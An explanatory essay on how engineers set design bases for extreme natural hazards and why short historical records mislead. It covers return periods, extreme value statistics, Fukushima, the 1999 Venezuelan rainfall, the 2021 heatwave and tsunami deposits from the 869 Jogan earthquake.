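# Beyond-design-basis events and the shortness of historical records

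## What a design basis is and why a short record can mislead

In 2009, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast, estimated that the highest tsunami the plant had to withstand was 6.1 metres. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was about 13 metres high, according to Synolakis and Kânoğlu's *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015).

Nobody can build a reactor, a dam, a sea wall or a power grid to survive everything that nature might do. Engineers and regulators therefore choose an extreme to build to, called the design basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, defines it in its 2022 glossary as "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account in the design" of a facility, which must withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. In practice, a design basis lists hazards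 and gives a size for each, such as the strength of ground shaking or the height of a flood. These sizes are usually based on records of past events, most of which cover a short period.

### The terms, on a river dike

Suppose engineers decide that a town's river dike must hold back a river level of 5 metres, and they build its top at 5.5 metres. Five metres is the design basis. A flood of 5.2 metres is an exceedance, an event larger than the design basis, but the town stays dry because the dike has a safety margin, which is the distance between the design basis and the level at which the structure fails. If the dike holds until water runs over the top, the margin is 50 centimetres. At 5.6 metres, water flows over the dike, erodes the landward slope and may open a breach. Engineers call such a point a cliff edge, because a rise of a few centimetres can flood a town that would otherwise have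 stayed dry.

A beyond-design-basis event is any event outside the design basis. The 5.2-metre flood is one, and so is an earthquake that cracks the dike in a dry summer, if nobody put earthquakes on the list. Official definitions differ. The IAEA's glossary goes by severity, and counts accidents with conditions worse than those of a design basis accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes by likelihood. Its *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies the term to accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were "judged to be too unlikely". *Beyond Design Basis*, a page from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, counts events that meet either criterion. The NRC's wording is the most useful because it makes clear that somebody judged how likely the event was, and had to base that judgement on some evidence.

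The town may also have a second, inner dike, backed up by pumps and an evacuation plan. Defence in depth means having several successive layers of protection, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. The IAEA's glossary lists five levels for a nuclear plant. The first three prevent faults, catch them early and control accidents within the design basis; the fourth limits a severe accident, and the fifth limits the harm from a large release of radioactive material. The layers give the protection their number suggests only if they fail independently. If the pumps and the warning sirens draw power from one substation on low ground, a flood that disables the substation stops both, which is a common-cause failure.

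Choosing the height of a dike usually starts with the annual exceedance probability, the chance that the river passes a given level in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a level with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years. Hydrologists call it the 100-year return level. The US government chose the 1% flood as the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program in the 1960s, as a fair balance between protecting the public and overly strict regulation, according to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

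The phrase "100-year flood" misleads many people, and USGS would prefer to drop it. A return period is only an average interval. Over 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and a house on ground it would reach has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

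### Three kinds of record

Assigning a probability to a level requires knowing how often natural events have reached it. *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) sorts the evidence on Japanese earthquakes into three kinds, and the same three kinds apply to evidence on floods and storms.

The instrumental record consists of measurements from seismometers or, for other hazards, river and tide gauges. It is the most accurate of the three records, but for earthquakes it covers only about a hundred years.

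Written records go back much further. The oldest Japanese record of an earthquake is of one in 599, but the early entries are sparse, and many don't contain enough information to estimate a magnitude. Records become good and plentiful only from the start of the Edo period in 1603, which leaves about 400 usable years. Chronicles give the date and place of damage fairly accurately, but the size of an event is harder to determine from them. The court chronicle that mentions the Jogan earthquake of 869, in north-eastern Japan, describes people unable to stay on their feet and a sea that flooded vast areas inland, yet the scale of that tsunami remained unclear for over a thousand years. Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, has a short written history, so no document mentions the giant tsunami that struck the east of the island in the 17th century.

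Tsunami deposits, the sheets of sand or mud that a tsunami leaves inland, and the marks of past slip on faults go back several thousand years. The dates have errors, researchers have to infer the size of each event by modelling, and natural conditions and human activity determine whether a deposit survives. This geological record is imprecise, but it is the only one of the three records that is longer than the intervals between the largest events.

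Whether a historical record includes a given type of earthquake depends largely on how often that type recurs. Where one plate of the Earth's crust dives under another, as off Japan's Pacific coast, earthquakes of about magnitude 8 often recur every few decades to two hundred years, so a few centuries of documents will include several. Earthquakes that break several segments of the plate boundary at once are rarer. Okamura gives an interval of about 500 years for the Hokkaido ones, and a thousand years or more for slip on a typical inland fault. Off north-eastern Japan, the official evaluations relied mainly on documents from the Edo period onward, which recorded many earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 but none of magnitude 9.

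### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an event has the same annual exceedance probability *p* every year, and each year's outcome is independent of the others. The chance that *n* years pass without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that a record of *n* years contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1,000-year event (*p* = 0.001), a 100-year record has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, chance of containing one, and a 400-year record has a 33% chance.

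On a coast where 1,000-year events do happen, nine centuries in ten contain none. A century of gauge records without such an event therefore barely helps distinguish that coast from a coast where the event is impossible.

A record with no exceedance still limits how frequent the event is likely to be. Statisticians find that limit by asking which annual probability *p* would make a clean record of *n* years only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial turns up no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that failing to observe an effect does not show that it is absent. For a river or a coast, a century with no exceedance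 still allows a rate of 3% a year, which is a return period of only 33 years.

| Length of record | Chance that it contains a 500-year event | ... a 1,000-year event | ... a 10,000-year event | Upper bound on the annual rate if the record is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 18% | 9.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 400 years | 55% | 33% | 4% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 years | 99.8% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |

The bottom row somewhat overstates what geology can show, since it assumes that the ground kept a trace of every event and that somebody found it. Even so, extending the record from 400 years to 3,000 raises the odds of having seen a 1,000-year event from one in three to near certainty. Even the longer record helps little with the rarest events. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone would take about 30,000 years without an event, so anybody who quotes such a rate is relying on other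 evidence, usually a curve fitted to smaller events and extended to larger ones.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticize the 3/*n* bound in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They compare it with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a probability distribution that states what one believed before seeing the data) and then update it. They argue that people who adopt the upper bound to be on the safe side can go wrong when they use it in a later decision, and that it is better to be candid than conservative by putting all the available information into the prior. That seems right for a coast, where a count of zero in a century of tide-gauge readings leaves out knowledge of the plate boundary offshore or of a chronicle entry from 869. But a prior can reflect complacency as easily as knowledge, while the 3/*n* bound at least does not depend on who computes it.

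All of this assumes that the yearly probability is constant, and it may not be. Changes in climate and land use can alter it, and estimates of it change as data come in. The Chehalis River in Washington State had more large floods after 1975 than between 1940 and 1975, so the estimated size of the 1-in-100 flood rose. *The "100-Year Flood"*, a fact sheet on the state's rivers, rightly calls the earlier estimate accurate for the data available at the time, but a dike built to it in 1975 would have been too low by the 1990s to hold back the 1-in-100 flood as estimated by then.

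### The view from a whole fleet

A site with a 1 in 10,000 annual probability of an exceedance has about a 0.4% chance of one over a 40-year working life, a risk its owner can reasonably accept. But 200 such sites accumulate 8,000 site-years over the same period. If the sites are independent, the chance of an exceedance at one or more of them is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Real sites are not independent, because one storm or one earthquake reaches many of them. This has been measured most clearly on rivers. In any year, the chance of a 100-year flood at one or both of two gauges is about 1% if they are close together on the same river, and 2%, according to USGS, if they are as far apart as Texas and Washington. Troutman and Karlinger (2003), in *Regional flood probabilities*, estimated that a 100-year flood occurs at one or more of 193 sites around Puget Sound in Washington State every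 4.5 years on average, which is a 22% chance each year. If the sites were independent, the chance would be 86%. About 25 independent sites would have the same 22% chance.

Dependence between sites lowers the chance of any exceedance, but it does not change the average number, which for the 200 sites stays at 0.8 in 40 years. It makes exceedances happen together more often. Around Puget Sound, a year with any 100-year flood must have one at about nine gauges on average to be consistent with each gauge's 1% annual chance. If all 200 sites were fully dependent, the chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years would fall from 55% to 0.4%, but any exceedance would then occur at every site on the same day.

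Besides being exposed to the same storms, sites can share the same estimation error. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate, and when every site derives it by the same method from equally short records, the results are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the true value were 1 in 1,000, we would expect eight exceedances across the fleet in 40 years.

Japan's nuclear stations provide a rough check on seismic design bases. *Why Worry*, an article from 2007, describes a quiet spell in which no big earthquake struck a nuclear facility, and government, industry and academics fell into the habit of underestimating the risk. Within two years, shaking then exceeded the seismic design criteria at three plants: Onagawa in August 2005, and Shika and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007. Nagasawa tabulates the later cases, which include Hamaoka in 2009 and Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Onagawa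 in the March 2011 earthquake. That makes at least seven exceedances from five earthquakes in under six years. Even among 200 sites, far more than Japan has, only about a tenth of one exceedance would be expected in that time if each site had a true annual probability of 1 in 10,000. Earthquakes cluster, and this was an active period, but clustering would have to be extreme to explain so large a difference.

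Most of those plants had enough safety margin to withstand the shaking. IAEA (2021) notes that in most cases where earthquakes exceeded a plant's design or evaluation basis, nobody identified significant damage from the ground motion. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that standards specify a safety factor of 1.5 on the ground motion of the design earthquake, and ask why flood calculations had no similar or larger margin when their uncertainty is much greater. A small earthquake also lets engineers check some of their assumptions about a site, but a small tsunami doesn't show them what happens when water floods it. According to the American Nuclear Society, the ground under Units 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi stood at 10 metres, which was 4.3 metres above the design tsunami level of 5.7 metres but below the tsunami's maximum height of 14 to 15 metres.

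### Design bases without a frequency

Some design bases have no return period. Engineers instead choose a bounding scenario, a single event severe enough to cover the milder ones of its kind, and show that the plant can cope with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives examples for reactors, including a break of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that drives water through the core. The IAEA's glossary calls this deterministic analysis, in which the analyst fixes single values for the key quantities and does not consider the probability of different sequences of events.

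The method is sound for pipes because the largest pipe in the plant sets a physical bound. Japan's first official guidelines on design shaking, from 1978, also worked by scenario. According to *History of design basis earthquake ground motion for nuclear power plants*, they called for the motion from the strongest possible nearby earthquakes and, for the most important equipment, the motion from an "unrealistically strong" one, taking into account earthquakes in the last 50,000 years. But deciding which earthquake is the "strongest possible" requires a judgement about the Earth. If the people who make it go by the largest earthquake in the catalogue, the answer depends on the length of the catalogue, and the calculation on the previous pages applies even though no one has written down a probability.

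Planners can choose the wrong design-basis event even when they have the evidence. After Fukushima, an NRC task force criticised reliance on design-basis events. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012), a commentary on the task force's report, notes that the method of choosing the event may vary between plants and that the choice may be arbitrary. It cites law professor Doug Kysar's example of the planner of New Orleans's flood defences, who left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations on the theory that they were outliers.

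## Estimating rare extremes from a few decades of measurements

An engineer who needs the 10,000-year sea level for a harbour but has only 60 years of tide-gauge readings must extend a curve far beyond the data. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, narrows down which curves are reasonable, and engineers use it to estimate return levels from short records of floods, waves, rain and heat. It rests on two undisputed theorems, but its results for very long return periods depend heavily on one parameter that can be estimated only very roughly from a short record.

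### The distribution of annual maxima

The simplest method uses only the highest reading from each calendar year. Suppose a year contains *n* independent readings, all drawn from the same distribution. As *n* grows, the largest reading approaches the highest value the distribution allows, which tells us very little. Statisticians therefore rescale it by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both chosen to suit *n*. Fisher and Tippett stated in 1928, and Gnedenko proved in 1943, that if the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges to anything other than a single fixed value, the limit must belong to one of three families, whatever distribution the readings came from.

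Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook, write the three families as one formula, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

Pr(annual maximum ≤ *x*) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ sets roughly where the annual maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread. The shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls off at high levels. If ξ is positive, the probability falls only as a power of the level, and there is no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(*x* − μ)/σ]}, known as the Gumbel distribution, and the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper bound of μ − σ/ξ.

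The highest tide of a century is also the highest of its ten decade maxima. A distribution of maxima must therefore keep its form, apart from a shift and a stretch, when we take the maximum of several draws from it, and only the generalized extreme value (GEV) family does that.

Real readings do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, since today's sea level depends on yesterday's and winter storms differ from summer ones. Mild dependence does little harm, and taking each maximum over a whole year makes the maxima comparable even when the seasons are not. The theorem also describes a limit for large *n*. At a desert rain gauge with ten wet days a year, the annual maximum is the largest of only ten values, and the GEV may be a poor approximation to its distribution.

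To get the return level for a return period of *T* years, set the formula equal to 1 − 1/*T* and solve for *x*:

*x*(*T*) = μ + (σ/ξ)[*y*^(−ξ) − 1], where *y* = −ln(1 − 1/*T*)

For ξ = 0 this becomes μ − σ ln *y*.

### One harbour, four shapes

Suppose the harbour's annual maxima have a location of 2.0 m, a scale of 0.4 m and a shape of 0.1. For the 100-year level, *y* is 0.01005 and *y*^(−0.1) is 1.584, so the level is 2.0 + 4 × 0.584, or 4.3 m. For the 10,000-year level, *y* is 0.0001 and *y*^(−0.1) is 2.512, so the level is 8.0 m. The table repeats the calculation for three other shapes.

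| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Annual chance of passing 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.8 m | 3.5 m | 4.4 m | none (upper bound 6.0 m) |
| 0 | 2.9 m | 3.8 m | 5.7 m | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 m | 4.3 m | 8.0 m | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 m | 5.0 m | 12.6 m | 1 in 240 |

The four curves lie within 33 cm of each other at the 10-year level, which the sea should exceed about six times in 60 years. But they are 8 metres apart at 10,000 years, the return period the Netherlands long used for its most important sea dikes.

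Sixty or so annual maxima are not enough to tell these shapes apart. The 65 annual maximum sea levels from Port Pirie, South Australia, for 1923 to 1987 are a standard teaching example. *Estimate a GEV on the Port Pirie sea-levels data*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS statistical software library, fits a location of 3.87 m, a scale of 0.198 m and a shape of −0.050, with a standard error of 0.133 on the shape. A textbook calculation on the same data gives the same estimates but a standard error of 0.098 on the shape. Even with the smaller error, neighbouring shapes in the table are only about one standard error apart. If the harbour's estimate were 0.05, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.25 and include all four shapes.

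Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of years. Separating neighbouring shapes by two standard errors would take about 250 years of maxima, and separating them by four would take about 1,000.

For Port Pirie, the 95% interval for the shape runs from −0.24 to 0.14, using the smaller standard error. Moving the shape from the bottom of that interval to the top, with the location and scale held at their fitted values, raises the 10,000-year level from 4.6 m to 7.6 m. Even the 100-year level, with a best estimate of 4.69 m, has a 95% interval of 4.50 to 5.27 m when derived from the full likelihood. That interval extends 19 cm below the estimate and 58 cm above it, so the error can be much larger in the dangerous direction, where the true level is higher than estimated.

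Many analysts have avoided the problem by assuming that the shape parameter is zero. The Port Pirie data are compatible with this, since a Gumbel curve fits them about as well as the full GEV, and it gives noticeably narrower intervals. But the extra precision comes from the assumption, because the same 65 maxima are also compatible with a shape of 0.1. For the imaginary harbour, that difference in shape changes the 10,000-year level by more than two metres.

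*Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* tests the method on the annual maxima of total energy in a simulated mid-latitude jet stream. That energy has a physical ceiling, so the shape parameter must be negative. A fit to 50 maxima nevertheless gave a positive value, which implies that the energy has no limit. The uncertainty in the shape parameter was as much as 600% of the estimate with 50 maxima, 1,387% with 100 (presumably because the estimate was close to zero), 45% with 300 and 21% with 1,000. The paper concludes that it is not quite safe to extrapolate from *n* annual extremes to return periods longer than *n* years. A 10,000-year level estimated from 60 years of readings exceeds that limit by a factor of more than 160.

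### Counting peaks over a threshold

Keeping only the highest reading from each year wastes data. A year with three violent storms contributes only the worst of them, while a calm year contributes a maximum that provides little information about storms. The alternative is to keep every event above a high threshold *u*.

In the 1970s Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved the theorem behind this method. Where the maxima have a GEV limit, the amount by which readings exceed *u* approaches the generalized Pareto distribution as *u* rises:

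Pr(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV. The theorem holds under the same conditions as the one for maxima, and the threshold must be high enough for the limit to be a good approximation. An analyst must also model how often events exceed the threshold, usually by assuming that they arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The *T*-year level is then *u* + (σᵤ/ξ)[(λ*T*)^ξ − 1].

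For the imaginary harbour with a shape parameter of 0.1, a threshold of 1.8 m gives 1.67 peaks a year and a scale σᵤ of 0.38 m. The 100-year level is 4.3 m, the same as from annual maxima. The two methods describe the same tail, but with the threshold method 60 years of measurements give about 100 data points instead of 60.

A lower threshold would supply still more data, but the theorem may no longer apply to the events it lets in. Analysts also have to treat a three-day storm as one event, since its three daily readings are not independent. The sea levels at Venice from 1931 to 1981 show how the gain in precision can mislead. Using the five highest levels of each year instead of one cuts the standard error of the shape parameter from 0.074 to 0.033, and using ten cuts it to 0.019. But the estimated location parameter rises from 111 cm to 119 cm and then 120 cm, a shift of more than three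 times its original standard error. If the extra levels came from the same limiting distribution, the estimate would have stayed roughly the same.

### Venezuela, December 1999

The daily rainfall series for the airport at Maiquetía, on the central coast of Venezuela, runs from January 1961 to December 1999 (R Documentation, *Maiquetia Daily Rainfall*). *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that simple extreme value techniques had given no particular cause for concern about future rainfall there. Then, in December 1999, more than 410 mm fell in one day, almost three times the previous maximum, and the disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people.

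Some invented but plausible figures show how a standard fit can miss an event as large as 410 mm of rain in a day. Suppose that annual maximum daily rainfall has a location of 50 mm and a scale of 20 mm, so that 410 mm is 18 scale units above the location. The annual probability of reaching 410 mm is 1 in 66 million with a shape of zero, about 1 in 2,000 with a shape of 0.2, and 1 in 490 with a shape of 0.3. A few decades of maxima do not distinguish well between those shapes, so an analyst who picks one and reports a single return period hides nearly all of the uncertainty.

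A Bayesian analysis accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. The analyst updates a prior over the location, scale and shape, then averages the probability of the event over all the parameter values that remain plausible. In the harbour example, the average annual chance of passing 6 m is 1 in 780 if the four shapes in the table have equal weight. Using only the middle shape, 0.05, gives 1 in 3,300. The chance rises so steeply with the shape that the heavy-tailed shapes supply most of the average, even though they have only half the weight.

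Coles and Pericchi accounted for uncertainty in this way, made fuller use of the available data, applied the limit theorems more carefully and allowed for conditions that change over time. They found the 1999 rain far more plausible than earlier analyses had. Their companion paper with Scott Sisson, *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (2003), gives the event a "sizeable probability" and concludes that people could have anticipated one like it within a reasonably short time. Heavy rain on successive days had made the disaster worse, so they repeated the analysis for rainfall accumulated over several days, with broadly similar results.

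They did this after the event, knowing which number a good method ought to make plausible. Their argument would be stronger if they had applied the same method to many other stations as of 1998 and counted how often it gave a false alarm. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2006) did extend the approach to other Caribbean records, including water levels in Lago de Managua in Nicaragua and rainfall at San Juan in Puerto Rico, and recommended it to the region's planners. Even without hindsight, if the data allow a heavy tail, the design number should reflect that, and a best-fitting curve alone does not.

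### Upper bounds that nature passed

A negative shape also gives an estimate of the largest event that can happen. Smith and Weissman describe an early example by the British meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson, who fitted the GEV by hand to 92 annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934. He estimated a shape of −0.26, a 1,000-year flood stage of 30.9 feet and an "absolute maximum" of 33.2 feet. In March 1936, the Connecticut River reached 37.6 feet at Hartford.

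The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Pacific Northwest heatwave of late June 2021. Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, and *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) puts excess deaths across the region at between several hundred and more than a thousand. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) describes two earlier studies that fitted the GEV to station temperatures from before 2021. The upper bound of the fitted distribution lay below the hottest temperatures of that June, so the method gave the event a probability of zero and could not estimate how likely another one might be.

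Smith and Weissman analyze annual maximum temperatures at Kelowna, British Columbia, deliberately leaving out 2021. The 37 maxima from 1984 to 2020 give a shape parameter of −0.42 with a standard error of 0.10, which is overwhelming evidence for an upper bound under a conventional test. The estimated bound is 39.8 °C, but Kelowna reached 44.6 °C on 30 June 2021. A fitted bound must be higher than every reading in the record, but it can be only slightly higher. The standard error does not reflect the risk that the bound is too low, because it is calculated as if the model were correct.

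They then let the location parameter vary with the climate. When it follows the global mean summer temperature, the upper bound for 2021 rises to 41.6 °C. When it follows the average temperature of the surrounding region, the bound rises to 44.5 °C, 0.1 °C below the recorded temperature. Part of that improvement is circular, because the regional average for summer 2021 includes the heatwave. A Bayesian version of the regional model gives a 56% probability that 44.6 °C was possible at all. Given how warm the region was that summer, the average annual chance of reaching that temperature is 0.35%, or about 1 in 300. Philip and colleagues, using different data and methods, estimate the chance of the event at about 1 in 1,000 in today's climate.

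Researchers have also tried to keep the bound from falling too low. Philip and colleagues included the 2021 temperatures in the fit, added long climate-model simulations, and found that human influence had made the heatwave about 2 °C hotter. Including the event guarantees that the fitted distribution allows it, so this method helps explain the heatwave but would not have provided a warning. Clarkson and colleagues used peaks over a threshold and reported that their bound no longer lay below the observed temperatures, which they attributed to the larger amount of data. Smith and Weissman have not checked that result and are somewhat sceptical that it solves the problem in general.

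### Storms of two kinds

Accounts of the heatwave differ on what made it unusual, which affects how much earlier measurements can reveal about it. *Explaining the unexplainable* says it differed from known cases because condensation in an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, had heated the air over the Pacific several days earlier. *Extremes on Rewind* also describes heating in a storm upstream, but says that past heatwaves shared similar ingredients and that the magnitude of several of them set 2021 apart. If the heatwave differed only in magnitude, the earlier maxima provide some information about it, however imprecise, but if it was of a different kind, 37 years of ordinary hot days may provide almost none.

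Fitting a GEV assumes a single population of events, but many coasts clearly have two, since tropical cyclones and ordinary gales both raise the sea. Suppose that the highest sea level caused by gales each year at a harbour follows a Gumbel distribution with a location of 2.0 m and a scale of 0.2 m, which puts the 10,000-year gale level at 3.8 m. Suppose also that a cyclone arrives once in 50 years on average, and that its peak level exceeds 2.5 m by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.8 m. The 10,000-year level is then 6.7 m, and gales contribute practically nothing to it. A 60-year record has a 30% chance of containing no cyclone, in which case the distribution would fit the record well but give a design level almost three metres too low.

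When a record contains extremes from two kinds of event, the remedy is to model each kind separately. If the two are independent, the chance that the annual maximum stays below a given level is the product of the chances that each kind's maximum does. The Australian Climate Service models wave heights from buoys this way, with one Gumbel distribution for tropical cyclones and another for other weather. It also tests whether the buoy records and simulated waves show signs of a mixture at all, which is sensible because a mixture model has more parameters to estimate from the same scarce data. *Extreme Value Analysis of the Coupled Coastal Hazard Prediction System (CCHaPS) Hindcast*, an Australian dataset of simulated waves and sea levels, fits a four-parameter mixed model to only 40 annual maxima at each location, alongside an ordinary GEV and a Gumbel.

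### Whether the past still describes the present

Every formula above assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution stays the same from year to year. In 2008 Milly and colleagues argued in a short *Science* article, "Stationarity Is Dead", that human-caused climate change had moved river flows and rainfall outside the range that planners could infer from the past, and that stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in 2015 with "Stationarity is undead". They objected to the usual response of fitting a trend to a short local record and extending it, though they did not deny that the climate is changing. The additional parameters add uncertainty, and an apparent trend may be a slow natural fluctuation. They argued that analysts should drop the stationary model only when they have a reason from outside the record, such as a known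 physical cause.

Letting the location parameter drift steadily over the years in OpenTURNS hardly improves the fit to the Port Pirie sea levels, and a test finds no evidence of a trend (*p* = 0.79). But the 95% interval for the drift runs from a fall of 20 cm to a rise of 16 cm over the whole record. A rise of one or two millimetres a year, about the pace of global sea-level rise in the 20th century, would fit inside that interval, so the test cannot show that the sea level was steady. An engineer who relied on the test would leave out a rise that other evidence supports. Even so, 16 cm is small compared with the 77 cm width of the interval for the 100-year level, so at Port Pirie the uncertainty about the shape parameter matters more than the trend.

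For extreme heat at Kelowna, linking the location parameter of the fitted distribution to regional temperature raised the estimated upper bound by 4.7 °C. The statistical evidence for the link was very strong, and there is also a physical reason to expect it. It therefore seems best to estimate the change from physical knowledge where it exists, and the spread around it from the local record. Floods are harder because land use, dams and rainfall all affect the same river.

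A changing climate also makes return periods less useful, because a "100-year level" must then be given for a specific date. The alternative is to calculate the chance of at least one exceedance during the structure's life. A dike with a 1% chance of exceedance each year has a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. If the annual chance rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the same period, the chance of at least one is 64%.

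### Getting more out of the same decades

A longer record would improve a poor estimate of the shape, but researchers have found several ways to improve it without waiting for more data. The oldest is to pool sites. An analyst assumes that all the gauges in a region share the same shape, lets the typical size of an extreme differ from place to place, and estimates the shape from all the records together. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) lists the ability to handle very short records as one advantage of this approach. Pooling twenty independent gauges, each with as many years of data as Port Pirie, would cut the standard error of the shape from about 0.1 to 0.02, which is enough to separate every row of the table.

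Real gauges are not independent. The 193 sites around Puget Sound behave like about 25 independent ones for the chance of a 100-year flood somewhere in the network. If the same ratio held for the shape parameter, pooling would cut its standard error by a factor of 5 instead of 14, which is still a large gain. But pooling fails when every record in the region is missing the same event. A hundred tide gauges along one stretch of coast can all cover the same century without recording a tsunami that happens once in a thousand years.

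Another approach estimates extremes from ordinary events. In a doctoral thesis on rainfall, Miniussi criticises the GEV approach for using the data poorly and for resting on assumptions that people often overlook and do not test. The thesis develops an alternative, the metastatistical extreme value distribution. For each year in the record, the analyst fits a distribution to all the wet days and raises it to the power of their number, which gives the distribution of that year's maximum. Averaging these distributions over the years gives the final curve. The method needs no limit theorem and includes differences between years directly. At Maiquetía, it would draw on the wet days among some 14,000 daily readings instead of 39 annual maxima.

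Using ordinary rain to estimate extreme rain assumes that both come from the same process. Where that is true, the extra data can make the estimate much more precise. On a coast with rare cyclones it is false, and the method would give a precise but wrong estimate because it extrapolates from drizzle and gales.

Computer models of the atmosphere offer a third source of data. A hindcast reconstructs the weather of particular past years, while an ensemble simulates weather that could have happened. The Australian hindcast fills the gaps between gauges with more than 1.4 million grid points along the coast, but it covers only 1981 to 2020 and adds no years to the record. An ensemble of 1,000 simulated years under today's climate does add years, and it avoids most of the dispute over stationarity because every run has the same climate. In the jet-stream experiment, going from 50 maxima to 1,000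 reduced the uncertainty in the shape from 600% of its value to 21%. On the Port Pirie figures, 1,000 maxima would reduce the standard error to 0.025, and neighbouring shapes in the table would then be four standard errors apart.

Those gains are only in precision. If a model produces cyclones that are too weak, a thousand simulated years will give a narrow interval around a level that is too low, and the short record limits how well the model's extremes can be checked against observations. Recent work also uses ensembles for other purposes. *Extremes on Rewind* generates 1,000-member ensembles that start from the final state of an event instead of its beginning, with the 2021 heatwave as one of its cases. Simulations of a past event are useful for studying how it developed, but they do not by themselves give its annual probability.

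Ensembles work for weather because researchers understand atmospheric physics well enough to simulate the weather many times. Nobody can yet simulate a plate boundary with comparable confidence, so researchers have to extend the earthquake and tsunami records with geological evidence.

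## Reading past disasters from sediments and other traces

The Jogan earthquake struck the province of Mutsu on 9 July 869, and a great tsunami followed. A few lines in the court chronicle were the main record of both until the late 1980s, when geologists found sand the tsunami had left behind. Over the next twenty years, researchers used that sand to estimate the earthquake's size and how often similar ones strike the coast. In March 2011, another tsunami flooded the same plains. Okamura, whose group did much of the work, calls it the first giant tsunami to strike an area where researchers had already reconstructed past ones from their deposits.

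### What the chronicle contained

The chronicle *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku* describes a flowing light as bright as day, collapsing buildings, cracks opening in the ground, and horses and cattle running loose. The sea roared like thunder, and the water reached the provincial castle. People had no time to get to boats or hills, and about a thousand drowned.

Satake, Namegaya and Yamaki (2008), in *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami in Ishinomaki and Sendai plains*, conclude that the Jogan tsunami must have been much larger on the Sendai Plain than the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. Those two killed about 22,000 and 3,000 people on the rocky Sanriku coast to the north but were no more than a few metres high on the plain, whereas the chronicle describes the plain turning into open sea. Little else can be settled from the chronicle. Most scholars take the castle it mentions to be Tagajo,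 north of Sendai, while some place it at Iwanuma, to the south. Seismologists put the magnitude at 8.6 in 1951 and 8.5 in 1970, but only by comparing the described damage with that of modern earthquakes.

### Finding and dating the sand

The Sendai and Ishinomaki plains consist of old beach ridges with low, wet ground between them. Peat built up slowly in those marshes, most of which are now rice paddies. When a tsunami crosses the beach, it picks up sand and drops it on the marsh, and new peat forms over it. A core from such a place shows a pale band of sand between two dark bands of peat.

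Shishikura, Sawai and Namegaya (2011), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan earthquake, the predecessor of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake*, report on nearly 400 cores. Many came from a geoslicer, a tool that extracts an undisturbed slice of ground. Survey teams worked inland from the coast in lines, usually taking a core every few tens of metres to a hundred metres, until they found no more sand. In more than 100 excavations on the Sendai Plain, the layer averaged 8 cm thick and was nowhere thicker than 30 cm, according to the review by Sugawara, Goto and colleagues (2012), *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits*. It generally thins inland, but so unevenly that the trend may not show in a single line of cores.

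The best evidence that this layer dates from 869 is that it lies just below ash that Towada, a volcano to the north, spread over the region when it erupted in 915. Geologists date the other layers with radiocarbon. Living plants take up carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die. The sand grains are far older than the tsunami that moved them, so laboratories date plant fragments from the peat immediately below the sand, which grew before the tsunami, and from the peat immediately above it, which grew afterwards. The tsunami happened between the two dates, unless a younger root or old driftwood has contaminated a sample.

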